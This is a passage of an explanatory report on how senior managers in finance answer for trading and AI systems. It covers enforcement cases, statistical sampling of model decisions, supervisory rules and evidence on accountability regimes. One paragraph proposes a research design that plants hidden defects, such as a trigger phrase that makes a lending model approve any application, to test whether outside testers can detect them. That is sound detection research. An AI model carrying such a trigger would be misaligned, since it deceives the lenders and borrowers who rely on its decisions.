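The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to have controls that prevent mistaken orders and orders above preset limits. Brokers must review at least once a year whether these controls work, and their chief executives must certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule. The SEC wanted senior management to take responsibility for these regular checks.

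Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. It stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls did comply, and the SEC held that this made the certificate defective. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting mistake and believed he was certifying compliance. He had received a report with supporting certificates from eight senior employees. That report contained a similar mistake, and all eight also believed that Knight complied.

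A correctly worded certificate would have met the formal requirement but been untrue, as the SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Their written description of the controls still omitted important systems when the chief executive signed, and he knew that revisions were pending.

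Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data when the market opened after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It made changes to prevent that mistake from happening again, but did not consider whether its systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The order was against the company alone. In a later case against Wilson-Davis, a broker in Utah, the SEC charged a chief executive over the certificate for the first time. He had signed it without being familiar with the rule, knowing who at the firm was responsible for complying with it, or making reasonable inquiries about the annual review. Fox Business' *SEC Charges Broker-dealer And Three Traders With Violating Short Sale Rules*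 identifies him as Paul Davis and reports that he settled while his firm contested the charges. The lawyer Nihal Patel wrote in *SEC Settles Charges against Broker-Dealer Personnel for Violating Market Structure Rules* that the case against the individuals seemed straightforward.

Davis had made no reasonable inquiries, whereas Knight's chief executive had written assurances from eight colleagues. The SEC did not explain in the Knight order why it took no action against him personally, but the difference fits the British approach, which lets a manager rely on competent people within reason. The Knight case also shows that an annual certificate gives the public little protection when everyone signs in good faith but nobody has asked the important question.

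### Hong Kong's cases over trading software

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) first disciplined a Manager-In-Charge in 2021, in a case about share placings and records of clients' orders rather than technology (HSF Kramer, *Hong Kong SFC disciplines first manager in charge*, 2021). The SFC has since disciplined several individuals over trading software that their clients supplied, and the case of Ho Hin Hang is the best documented.

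Ho was a director and responsible officer of the broker Lion Futures, which let five clients connect their own software to its trading system between May 2017 and July 2019. One of the programs, Xinguanjia, allegedly let clients create sub-accounts and sell access to investors in mainland China, who could then trade without opening accounts in Hong Kong. A broker in that position may not know whose money it is handling.

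Lion asked its clients to fill in a questionnaire about their trading and how they controlled its risks. Ho approved four of the five connections. According to the SFC's *Statement of Disciplinary Action*, he said that his only check on the software was reviewing these questionnaires. The firm's tests covered only whether the connection ran smoothly and without delay. Lion had no record of verifying the clients' answers, and some clients had not submitted all the forms.

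Lion claimed that two responsible officers and an assistant technology manager had helped check and test the software, but those staff said they had not. The SFC later found that clients had bought from themselves in 1,098 trades across five accounts. Such trades can be a sign of money laundering, and the firm's controls had not detected them.

The SFC held that Lion could not properly assess the software's risks without thorough knowledge of its features and functions. It attributed the firm's failures up to September 2018 to Ho, who supervised the whole business, including its technology, during that period. The SFC had already fined the firm HK$2.8 million when it banned Ho from the industry for five months from May 2025.

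This requirement for knowledge goes further than anything in the Abarca notice, but the SFC applied it to the firm. The SFC criticised Ho for failing to make sure somebody had investigated the software, and did not say he had to be able to investigate it himself. He had held several Manager-In-Charge functions, but not the one for information technology.

Other brokers made the same mistake with the same kind of software. The SFC's *Statement of Disciplinary Action* against Tang Kai Shing records an eight-month suspension for failures at Rifa Futures. Conventus Law reports that 310 of the firm's clients used programs it had not checked or tested. The SFC also fined Xinhu HK$9 million and suspended Ngai Wai for nine months, according to its *Statement of Disciplinary Actions* against them. The chief executive of Freeman Commodities was suspended for ten months, according to Mondo Visione's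 *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Suspends Pun Hong Hai* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong SFC Imposes Sanctions on a Futures Firm for AML Breaches* (2023) describes similar action against two officers of Jinrui Futures. These cases are mainly about money laundering, so they are weak precedents for cases where a system breaks down or makes bad decisions.

The SFC has fined firms when their trading technology failed. It fined Interactive Brokers HK$4.5 million after two incidents in which share prices jumped by 48.7% and 126%, according to Finextra's *Hong Kong watchdog fines Interactive Brokers $4.5m over trading systems*. In July 2026 it fined Luk Fook Securities HK$2.1 million over a 2022 cyberattack that kept clients off its online trading platforms. A central server at the firm had antivirus protection about a year out of date and held passwords in an unencrypted spreadsheet.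 Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong SFC Takes Enforcement Action Against Firm for Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2026) calls this the first known SFC case over a cyberattack on a firm's trading systems. The SFC did not pursue any individual, but it had stressed the role of the Manager-In-Charge of Information Technology in a circular that June, and Gibson Dunn expects individual accountability to feature in future cases.

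The case against an individual that comes closest to involving a cyberattack concerned a fake email address. Tung Tai Securities sold a client's shares and sent about US$3.3 million to overseas accounts on instructions from an address similar to the client's (Mondo Visione, *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Reprimands And Fines Tung Tai Securities*, 2025). Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission suspended one of the firm's managers for three months and two weeks (Mondo Visione, *Hong Kong Securities And Futures Commission Suspends Loretta Lee Si Kar*, 2025). The firm needed to confirm who had sent the instructions, which hardly requires technical knowledge.

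### Signing for work one has not checked

No executive can personally check everything she signs for, and neither the PRA nor the SEC demanded that. But when Abarca signed, he told the board that he was satisfied, not what he had checked. He could have written that on 5 April SABIS had expected to be ready, that the critical subcontractors had confirmed this, mostly with conditions, and that the last tests had finished that day and covered one of the two data centres. A director with no technical background could have asked a useful question about any of those facts.

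Adding more signatures would not have solved the problem. Knight's chief executive had eight supporting certificates, but they were based on reviews that had never considered a malfunction in the router, so eight people's agreement gave little more assurance than one person's. Ho's approvals depended on questionnaires filled in by the clients who wanted the connection. In each case, somebody needed to look at the system or the test results instead of relying on the account of the people who wanted to go ahead.

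When the vendor of the fraud system writes that it is confident in the new model, the chief operating officer should ask which version it tested, on which customers, with what results and what it left out. She can have her data scientists repeat some of the tests. She can then use the bank's launch form to separate what her own staff found from what the vendor told them.

Being so candid is risky for her. If she records that nobody tested the model on newcomers and launches it anyway, an investigator will have proof that she knew about the gap. She would need to record why she thought the risk was acceptable, and a board that read her reasons might well tell her to wait for the test.

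## What a manager can learn about an AI system without understanding its workings

### How much firms say they understand

In 2024 the Bank of England and the FCA asked 118 financial firms, including 50 UK banks, how well they understood the AI they used. Of the firms using AI or planning to, 34% reported "complete understanding" and 46% "partial understanding", according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The published results do not break down the remaining fifth. Rathi and Edwards cited the same survey on regulatory barriers.

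The firms rated their own understanding, and nobody checked their answers. Some could fairly claim complete understanding of a simple scoring formula. But 17% of the AI uses they reported involved foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which are opaque even to their builders. Some of the 34% of firms that claimed complete understanding presumably meant something more modest, such as knowing what a model is for and how well it performs.

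Firms that only partly understood their AI systems mostly attributed this to using models bought from other companies. Outside suppliers provided the AI in a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. Part of the problem is therefore that firms have limited access to the workings of the models they buy.

Among firms already using AI, 84% nevertheless had a person accountable for their AI framework. The Bank of England's percentages imply that at least about 40 firms had such a person without claiming complete understanding of the technology. The chief operating officer with the fraud system is therefore in a common position, and she needs to know what she can find out about the system without fully understanding it.

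### Tests and independent validation

Before launch, the bank's data scientists can run the fraud system on past payments already known to be honest or fraudulent. From the results, the chief operating officer can learn how many thefts the system would have caught, how many honest customers it would have stopped, and how both figures would change if the bank made the system stricter.

In December 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published observations on how financial institutions manage AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* lists more thorough tests, which change the inputs slightly, measure results separately for different groups, put the model under stress and simulate attacks on it. A finance director could suggest some of these herself,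 for example by asking what the system does when a thief splits one large payment into ten small ones.

Tests on old payments cannot show how the system will handle a fraud that nobody has tried yet. They also reveal little about conditions the testers left out, as TSB discovered with its second data centre. According to the Mills Review, general-purpose models may also answer similar questions differently when the wording or context varies. A single correct answer is therefore weak evidence, so testers should ask the same thing many times and in many ways.

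In independent validation, people who did not build the model repeat the tests and question the choices behind them. The chief operating officer learns whether the developers' results hold up when someone with no stake in the launch examines them. But validators often use the developers' data, and if those data include few newcomers to Britain, both teams can miss the same fault. If the firm bought the model, validators may have only the documents the vendor agreed to provide.

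### What a clean sample proves

After launch, staff can check a sample of real decisions. Suppose a lender's model decides 100,000 loan applications a month, and experienced staff review 2,000 of those decisions, chosen at random, and find no mistakes. The manager in charge would not be justified in reporting, from this sample, that the model makes no mistakes.

Let *p* be the true share of bad decisions. The chance that all 2,000 randomly chosen decisions are sound is (1 − *p*)^2,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%. If *p* were any higher, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in twenty, so statisticians call 0.15% the 95% upper bound. With 100,000 applications a month, there could be up to 150 bad decisions a month within that bound.

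The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the upper bound, which is roughly 3 divided by *n* after *n* checks with no errors. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. The manager can work this out on a phone, without knowing whether the model is a formula or a neural network. If her staff find one mistake instead of none, the bound rises to about 0.24%.

Now suppose the model changes every week and staff check 500 decisions by each version. If they find no bad decisions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, on each version's rate of bad decisions. The four samples together amount to 2,000 checks, so they still limit the bad decisions for the whole month to about 150. But all 150 could have come from one version. If that was the newest version and it stays in use, it could make 600 bad decisions in the following month. To keep the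 bound at 0.15% for every version, the lender would have to check 2,000 decisions a week.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad decision they see. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 0.3%.

A random sample can miss all the errors when they are concentrated in one group. If 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants have recently moved to Britain, and the model wrongly refuses 10% of them but treats everyone else correctly, it makes 100 bad decisions a month. A random sample of 2,000 will contain only about 20 newcomers, and in roughly one month out of seven it will contain none of the bad decisions.

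Even if staff find no errors in the sample, 20 newcomers are too few to show much. The upper bound on their error rate would still be about 14%, so as many as 140 of every 1,000 newcomers could have their applications wrongly decided. The manager could fix this with little effort by asking for a separate check of 300 newcomers, which would lower the bound to 1% if staff found no errors, but nothing in the monthly report would prompt her to ask.

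Sampling is also nearly useless for ruling out very rare disasters. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million decisions, the lender would need to check three million decisions and find no failures. It would have to check every application for two and a half years without changing the model.

### Monitoring, limits and the off switch

Monitoring a system's results over time lets staff notice when a model that passed its tests begins to do worse. This decline, usually called model drift, often happens because conditions have changed, for example when thieves invent new tricks or customers start to shop differently. In the 2024 survey, 88% of the firms using AI told the Bank of England that they tracked accuracy or related measures.

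How much a manager can learn from an AI system's results depends on whether its mistakes come to light. An honest customer whose card is blocked by the fraud system will probably ring the bank that day. A borrower who should have been refused a loan may take two years to default. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses goes elsewhere, and the lender never finds out that he would have repaid. The lender's figures could therefore look excellent while it turned away thousands of good customers. To check for this, the lender could approve a small random share of the applicants the model would refuse and see how many repay, but some of them will default.

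From a limit, a manager learns how much harm the model can do before somebody steps in, but nothing about the model itself. If the lending model may approve no more than 100 loans an hour, each of up to £10,000, it cannot lend more than £1 million in an hour, however badly it behaves. For rare failures that no affordable test would find, a limit is much better protection than more testing. But it restricts only the quantity it applies to, so an hourly cap on blocked payments would not stop the fraud system from blocking the same newcomers every day.

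The power to switch a system off is useful only if the bank has something to use instead. If a person needs ten minutes to decide a loan application, 100,000 applications a month would take more than a hundred full-time staff. A bank that has kept only a few of them will be very reluctant to turn the model off. The manager should find out whether the bank can cope without the model before an emergency, perhaps by turning it off on a quiet Sunday and seeing how long the queue gets.

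### What supervisors ask for

Supervisors in Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore want firms to use most of these methods. The PRA's principles on model risk, known as SS1/23, apply to banks that calculate capital with their own approved models. There are five:

1. The bank should know what models it has and rank them by risk.
2. The board should set the framework for managing them, and a named senior manager should answer for that framework.
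3. Developers should test their models and document how they work.
4. People independent of the developers should validate them.
5. The bank should restrict or adjust a model that performs poorly.

The PRA also expects a bank to make sure that a model it buys meets the standards it applies to its own. The senior manager responsible for model risk is accountable for the framework, not for every decision to use a model, so the chief operating officer could not hand responsibility for the fraud system to that colleague.

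Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024, effective immediately. According to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024), firms were using these models to answer clients through chatbots, summarise information and write research reports. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* explains that the circular also covers products firms buy from others.

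The Hong Kong regulator wants senior managers closely involved throughout a system's life. Freshfields reports that they must make sure qualified people oversee the development of an in-house model or the purchase of an outside one, and that firms which build or customise a model must validate it before deployment. The purchasing requirement would be particularly useful to the chief operating officer, because it is best to learn before signing a contract that a vendor will not share its test results. Investment advice and research count as high-risk uses that need further safeguards, according to Ocorian's *Generative AI* (2025).

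The newest rules are Singapore's guidelines on AI risk, which MAS published in final form on 7 October 2026 after consulting on a draft from November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and every form of AI. Institutions must meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems by October 2027, and those on controls and capability by October 2028 (The Business Times, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, 2026; The Straits Times, *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, 2026).

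Under the guidelines, each institution keeps an inventory of its AI that records what each system may do, what data trained it and who is accountable for it. A bank that uses AI to proofread emails needs only basic policies, while one that uses it to decide on loans needs much stricter controls. The board and senior management must oversee the risks, but according to The Business Times they need not set up an AI committee if existing committees can do the job. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents.

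Neither SS1/23 nor MAS's principles-based approach specifies how many decisions the lender should check. The manager in the example would have to choose between 500 and 2,000 checks a week, and defend her choice afterwards. She could defend it more easily if she had written down the resulting bound on bad decisions and compared it with the number the board was willing to accept.

### When a supplier changes the model

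A bank that rents a model over the internet may not control which version it is using. The supplier might update the model to correct a fault or cut costs, replacing the version the bank tested. After each change, earlier samples are weaker evidence about the system now making decisions. If the bank does not know about the change, it will keep combining the results of checks on two different models.

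According to the Mills Review, the bank's managers remain accountable "even where aspects of model behaviour, performance and change sit outside their direct control". This is demanding, but a manager can negotiate for advance notice, as the FCA now suggests, and for the right to stay on the old version while her staff test the new one. Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, a commentary on MAS's draft, also mentions contingency plans and continuing oversight of suppliers.

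She can also look for changes that nobody has announced. Her data scientists could keep 1,000 old loan applications and run them through the model every morning. Suppose the model's answers vary a little, so that about five decisions normally differ from the day before. If 60 change one morning, somebody has probably altered the model or the instructions around it. She can then ask whether the new version is better or worse, which the test does not show, and lower the model's limits while she waits for an answer. The test misses changes that affect only applications unlike those in the set.

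MAS's 2024 observations call for "compensatory testing" of outside models, meaning that the institution runs its own tests to make up for what it does not know about the model. MAS's final guidelines add that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing an outside service whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level. Replacing a service may be hard, since the three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named to the Bank of England in 2024, up from 18% two years earlier.

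A bank may not know it has an AI model if a software company added one to a product the bank already used. Firms in the 2024 survey expected these "hidden" models to be among the fastest-growing risks. Singapore's inventory will include them only if somebody asks suppliers what their products contain.

An unannounced change would probably be a good defence for a manager in the first few hours of a failure, but it would be a poor one after three weeks, because a daily check would have alerted her long before then.

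### When people only approve or observe

Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive director who led the review, argues that the manager's difficulty depends on how much the system does without a person. His team received 140 written submissions and arranged the uses of AI on a scale of five levels, named after the role that remains for the human. Applied to a lender, they look like this:

1. **Operator.** A loan officer asks the AI to summarise an applicant's bank statements.
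2. **Collaborator.** The officer and the AI work through the applicant's finances together.
3. **Consultant.** The AI recommends a decision, and the officer makes it.
4. **Approver.** The AI prepares the loan, and the officer authorises it.
5. **Observer.** The AI lends within limits that people set in advance, and the officer watches the results.

The Mills Review finds that the senior managers regime works well at the first three levels, although at the third the officer must be able to challenge the recommendation. At the fourth, overseeing the process becomes harder. At the fifth, the officer is still clearly accountable but will probably struggle to prove that people had meaningful control.

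How much a manager can learn about the system depends partly on what the records contain. When a loan officer makes the decision, the file should include her reasons, and an investigator can ask her about them. When she only authorises what the AI has prepared, the file may contain only her approval, which doesn't show whether she read the application. When she only observes, no human decides on the individual loan, so the manager has to rely on evidence about the system as a whole. Drift and opacity make that evidence less reliable.

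The manager could test the officers who approve applications as well as the model. Her staff could slip some applications with obvious faults into the queue and count how many the officers stop. If the officers approve nearly all of them, their signatures provide very little assurance.

The scale measures only part of what makes a system hard to answer for. The fraud system blocks payments in a fraction of a second, so the bank's staff are already observers, as they were when banks used automatic rules long before machine learning. As Mills notes, many older systems did one well-defined job and behaved predictably once in use. A narrow system at the fifth level, with visible mistakes and a working cap, may be easier to answer for than a chatbot at the third level that persuades tired staff to accept its advice.

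In 2024, only 2% of the AI uses that firms reported to the Bank of England involved fully autonomous decisions. That share may soon rise. The Mills Review cites a 2026 survey in which more than half of industry respondents were piloting or deploying AI agents, though mostly for limited tasks and under human supervision.

Mills thinks two developments could make it easier for managers to show that they took reasonable steps. Future models may be less opaque, and assurance tools, used both before launch and during use, could help managers prevent breaches, including those that start with an outside supplier, though he cites no trial of these tools. He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can demonstrate reasonable steps and expect firms to keep testing systems after launch.

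### How to find out whether assurance is enough

The enforcement cases show that poor assurance failed at TSB and Knight Capital. They do not show whether assurance can replace understanding, because banks where good assurance prevented a disaster do not appear in enforcement notices.

The regulators could begin by counting the serious AI failures at firms that claimed complete understanding of their models and at firms that claimed only partial understanding. They would have to compare similar systems, because firms that understand their models completely may have chosen models that are easier to understand. If the two groups did equally well with models of the same type and importance, understanding would matter less than critics think.

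A firm could check how reliably its tests predict error rates. Before each launch, it would record the highest error rate that its tests made plausible, and someone independent would later measure the real rate. If the predictions are 95% upper bounds, the real rate should exceed them in no more than about one launch in twenty. If it exceeded them in one launch in four, managers would be relying on tests that made their systems look safer than they were.

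Researchers could get a more direct answer by building several lending models and hiding a known defect in some of them, such as a bias against newcomers or a tendency to approve any application containing a certain phrase. One team would see only the models' decisions, as a bank with a secretive vendor does. Another would also have the training data and access to the models' inner workings. If the first team found nearly everything the second did, managers could rely on outside testing with some confidence. If it kept missing one type of fault, regulators would know where to insist on access or on tight limits.

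Researchers would need to test separately whether executives make good use of the evidence. They could give finance directors and engineers the same test reports, include some systems that nobody should launch, and compare which systems each group refuses. If the finance directors approved the bad systems more often, a short course on what tests leave out might reduce the difference, and the researchers could test that too.

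## Whether personal accountability changes behaviour

Most evidence on the effect of the UK regime comes from asking the people it applies to. Academics have interviewed some of them at length, but very few researchers have compared banks before and after the rules took effect. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on accountability, mostly with students.

### What firms told their regulator

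In early 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94% of the senior managers who answered, and 96% of the teams that run the regime inside firms, thought the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the firms were answering their own supervisor. The PRA itself advised "a degree of caution" about the results. The senior manager who filled in the form at each firm was also responsible for implementing the regime, and so was partly assessing their own work. Managers were a little less positive about changes in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues, with 83% reporting an improvement and 14% no change.

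In the detailed answers, 94% of firms said the regime had improved handovers between senior staff, 85% said it had improved compliance and ethics training, and 71% said it had improved culture. Only 47% saw better whistleblowing procedures. Better handovers are easier to achieve and to notice than better culture, but they are still useful, because a chief operating officer who inherits a fraud-detection system would be much better off with a written account of its known faults.

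Half the firms thought the industry had become more risk-averse. Some blamed this partly on not knowing what documentation the PRA expected. The question did not cover which risks managers had avoided, so the answer could be evidence for or against the regime.

In the survey, most firms (83%) reported that the regime had not made senior roles hard to fill, but a few had trouble filling the chief operating officer's role because its responsibilities are so broad. Others told the Prudential Regulation Authority that, partly because of demand for technical skills, they struggled to recruit from information technology and digital services, where the regime is less familiar. If the regime does deter technical people, the named executive is more likely to be someone who cannot understand the engineers' work.

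Junior staff have less reason than senior managers to flatter the regulator. The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asks bank employees every year whether senior leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This modestly supports the regime, but the group of employees surveyed widened over those years, and the board had no comparable group outside the regime. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, an earlier survey of 60 senior managers at 25 institutions by the trade association UK Finance found more caution at the top and less evidence of change lower down.

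### The replies behind the 2025 and 2026 reforms

The regulators asked again in 2023, in a public discussion paper that drew 140 responses. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025) gives the results, which combine survey scores with FCA staff's reading of the responses that did not use the survey.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The regime has made it easier to hold individuals to account | 89% | 2% |
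| The fitness rules help firms appoint qualified senior managers | 78% | 5% |
| The regime has improved safety, soundness and conduct within firms | 71% | 8% |
| The regime has made it easier for firms to discipline staff | 57% | 12% |

Respondents were more confident that someone could now be held accountable than that behaviour had improved as a result. Some critical respondents said that individual accountability might lead senior managers to work in silos and protect themselves at the expense of the firm and its customers.

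HM Treasury was more critical of parts of the regime, concluding in April 2026 that several of the statutory requirements "don't deliver additional improvements in governance or conduct". Its own consultation drew 58 responses. Several respondents described the annual certificate for staff below senior managers as a formality, while a small minority said that certification supports a culture of accountability at that level. Firms would save money if certification were abolished, so their view of its value calls for the same caution as their praise for the regime as a whole, and neither measures conduct.

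### What academics found

Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, examined how Parliament designed the regime, how the regulators applied it, and whether rules can change a culture. She concluded that the regime could improve banking culture but "inconsistent messaging and irresolute application" were holding it back. Her analysis is legal, so it bears on whether the regime ought to work but cannot show how much anyone's behaviour changed.

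Hickman then joined Alan Brener of University College London to interview people who had put the regime into practice or were subject to it. Hickman and Brener (2025), in *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, report that all their interviewees seemed to agree that documentation and accountability had improved, but disagreed about culture and professionalism. Many thought that firms had made an intense effort in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere.

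In *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, a research summary, Hickman and Brener (2024) report that some interviewees described managers who "lawyer up" or avoid risk for fear of personal liability. Others thought managers now took decisions more conscientiously. The same manager could easily do both. The interviewees did not support the claim that candidates demand "danger money" for senior posts.

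Australia's first regime, which began with the large banks in July 2018, has received somewhat closer study. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, combined a survey with 41 interviews at 15 organisations. They interviewed both the named executives and their direct reports, who could notice whether the executives had started asking harder questions. They found that executives felt more accountable, and that this encouraged slower and more careful thinking. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* describes the effect as empowering, because decisions got made and problems got resolved. This contrasts with the defensive manager in the British interviews, although Hickman and Brener note that critics in Australia also complain of fear-driven behaviour.

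All these researchers relied on what people said about a change they had lived through. Nobody had recorded how the same managers made decisions beforehand.

### The missing comparison

A stronger study would measure outcomes such as misconduct, losses or staff turnover rather than opinion, and would compare managers who had come under a regime with similar managers who had not. Very little work of this kind exists. The closest quantitative studies test pay rules rather than personal accountability. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* uses data on staff at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019 to see whether banks raised or rearranged pay in response to the bonus cap and to rules that delay bonuses. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) uses the end of the cap in October 2023 to study banks' risk and their value to shareholders.

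The effect of the senior managers regime would be hard to test because pay rules covered many of the same people over the same years. A bank that became more careful after 2016 might have been responding to either. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) ran into this problem when it looked at pay. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they had cut the bonus of someone responsible, but the PRA could not confirm that the regime had added anything to the effect of the pay rules.

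Turnover figures are also hard to interpret. Simmons & Simmons report, from a freedom of information request, that the number of senior management roles held fell by more than 7,000 between 2021 and August 2025. Frightened executives might have left, but firms might also have merged, closed or given two roles to one person. The regime was in force throughout this period, so the figures don't cover its introduction.

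Because the rules reached firms at different times, researchers could test whether customer complaints or operational failures fell first at the firms covered first. In Britain the regime reached banks in March 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms in December 2019. In Australia large banks came under the rules a year before smaller ones. But British insurers already had a lighter version of the regime before the full one applied, which would shrink any difference. And a royal commission was publicly questioning executives of Australia's large banks when the rules took effect there, which was probably frightening enough to change their behaviour without the rules.

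Misconduct figures have a further problem. If accountability makes managers report trouble sooner, recorded misconduct will rise just as behaviour improves.

### The enforcement record

By January 2023, nearly seven years after it began, the regime had produced one penalty. Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, was fined for trying to identify a whistleblower. In *Reforming Bank Culture*, Hickman (2023) thought the fine inadequate because it was only a fraction of Staley's annual pay.

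The PRA fined Carlos Abarca of TSB in April 2023 and Mr Hunter, a former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, in early 2024. A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* (2024) counts the Hunter case as the third successful case against a senior manager under the conduct rules, and the second about reasonable steps.

Hunter had at various times done some or all of the work of chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer. The PRA set out separately what it expected of him in each role. In judging him, it considered his experience, which included running risk at another bank, and his close involvement in negotiating the transactions at issue. He agreed as part of the settlement never to work in a regulated activity again. He knew a great deal about what he was doing, so his case, like Abarca's, does not show how a regulator would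 treat a manager who lacked expertise.

By 8 July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of its conduct rules. Of these, 22 were still running, and eight of the other 76, about one in ten, had ended in a fine. Six of the fines came with a ban. The FCA did not count penalties that the person could still appeal. These figures are not directly comparable with the law firm's earlier count, because the FCA's conduct rules cover nearly all financial staff and its total omits cases that the PRA brought alone.

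Senior managers have faced very little risk of a penalty. The PRA counted about 7,850 approved senior management functions at its firms in 2020, so three successful cases in eight years, all at banks, is roughly one a year for every 20,000 functions. The risk of an investigation is greater. The PRA opened investigations into 26 people between January 2016 and 2020, or about one a year for every 1,500 functions, though many of those cases concerned the older rules. People who responded to the FCA stressed that a long investigation can badly damage someone's career and wellbeing, whatever its outcome.

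The average of one in 1,500 is also misleading, because regulators mostly investigate after something has gone wrong. A chief operating officer is very unlikely to be interviewed on an ordinary day, but her chances are far higher if her fraud system locks thousands of people out of their accounts for a week. She knows this when she decides whether to launch the system.

### Whether few cases mean success

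Hickman raises two explanations for why there have been so few cases. Regulators may have been slow and timid, in which case people who take big risks for big rewards have no reason to worry. Or the regime may have worked so well that there was little to punish. The number of cases cannot show which explanation is right, because it would be low either way.

Firms' disciplinary reports offer limited evidence on whether behaviour changed. A firm must tell the regulator when it disciplines someone for breaking the conduct rules, and cutting the person's pay counts as discipline. In roughly four and a half years to October 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about certified staff, which it called a modest number. During an overlapping period, firms cut bonuses after nearly 400 serious incidents. The two figures cover different groups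 of people, and a manager can lose a bonus for poor results without breaking a rule. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that firms did not report some misconduct or classified it as something else, which makes it less likely that misconduct had nearly disappeared.

Part of the shortage is due to delay, because cases take years. The FCA still imposed 26 sanctions under the old Approved Persons Regime between 2022 and July 2025. It also denies that enforcement is the main purpose of the senior managers regime, which it uses every day to approve and supervise managers. In 2019, around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. HSF Kramer's *FCA Enforcement* describes a higher threshold for opening cases and more use of other tools, including signed attestations from senior managers. A supervisor who asks which executive will fix a problem,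 and by when, may change that executive's behaviour, but enforcement statistics would not record the change.

Several firms told the FCA that the threat of enforcement would fade if it kept producing so few results. Hickman and Brener's interviewees seemed less worried about the number of cases, except for the signal it sends. They may be right about the conscientious majority of managers, who would probably check the fraud system anyway, but the minority who would not have little reason to start if the regulator rarely punishes anyone.

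Sceptics doubt that even frequent punishment would change behaviour much. Before Australia's regime began, The Conversation's *The government's bank reforms wouldn't have saved us a royal commission* drew on research into white-collar crime to argue that there was little empirical evidence that such rules affect behaviour. But a fraudster who expects to escape punishment is a poor model for a chief operating officer who might skip a test because she is busy.

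### Experiments with automated aids

Experiments can show cause and effect, which surveys and enforcement figures cannot. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students track a target and watch a set of gauges in a simulated flying task, with help from an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes the aid did not report a problem that the gauges showed, or recommended something that the gauges contradicted.

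Students who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions relied less blindly on the aid than students who were accountable for other aspects of the task or for nothing. Lapses in attention led students to miss problems that the aid had not flagged. They followed its bad advice partly because they thought the aid was more likely to be right than they were.

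This is encouraging for supporters of personal accountability, but it mattered what the students had to answer for. A chief operating officer whose bonus depends on launching the fraud system by June is also accountable, but for meeting a deadline, which is the wrong target.

Professionals responded differently in *Automation Bias* (1998), an earlier, similar study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues ran with airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their errors. Pilots who said they felt responsible for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer mistakes, whether or not they had been told they would be accountable. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel responsible. Either way, making professionals accountable to one more person may do little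 to change their behaviour when they already answer for their passengers' lives, and the same could apply to an executive who already answers to a board, auditors and shareholders.

A newer experiment with AI advice suggests that the problem gets worse as systems improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess job applications using AI of varying quality. Recruiters with better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with worse AI. Dell'Acqua did not vary whether recruiters had to justify their choices, so the experiment does not show whether accountability would have kept them alert. But it suggests that the chief operating officer's staff will be least watchful when the fraud system has a long record of being right.

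### When accountability improves judgement

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of research on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), and found that it sometimes improves judgement, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes judgement worse. People tend to shift towards their audience's view when they know what it is, and to look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves. Accountability can also lead people to weigh irrelevant details, because they are anxious not to ignore anything.

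It encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn, before they have made up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that:

- has views they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- is interested in how they decide more than in the result;
- is reasonably well informed;
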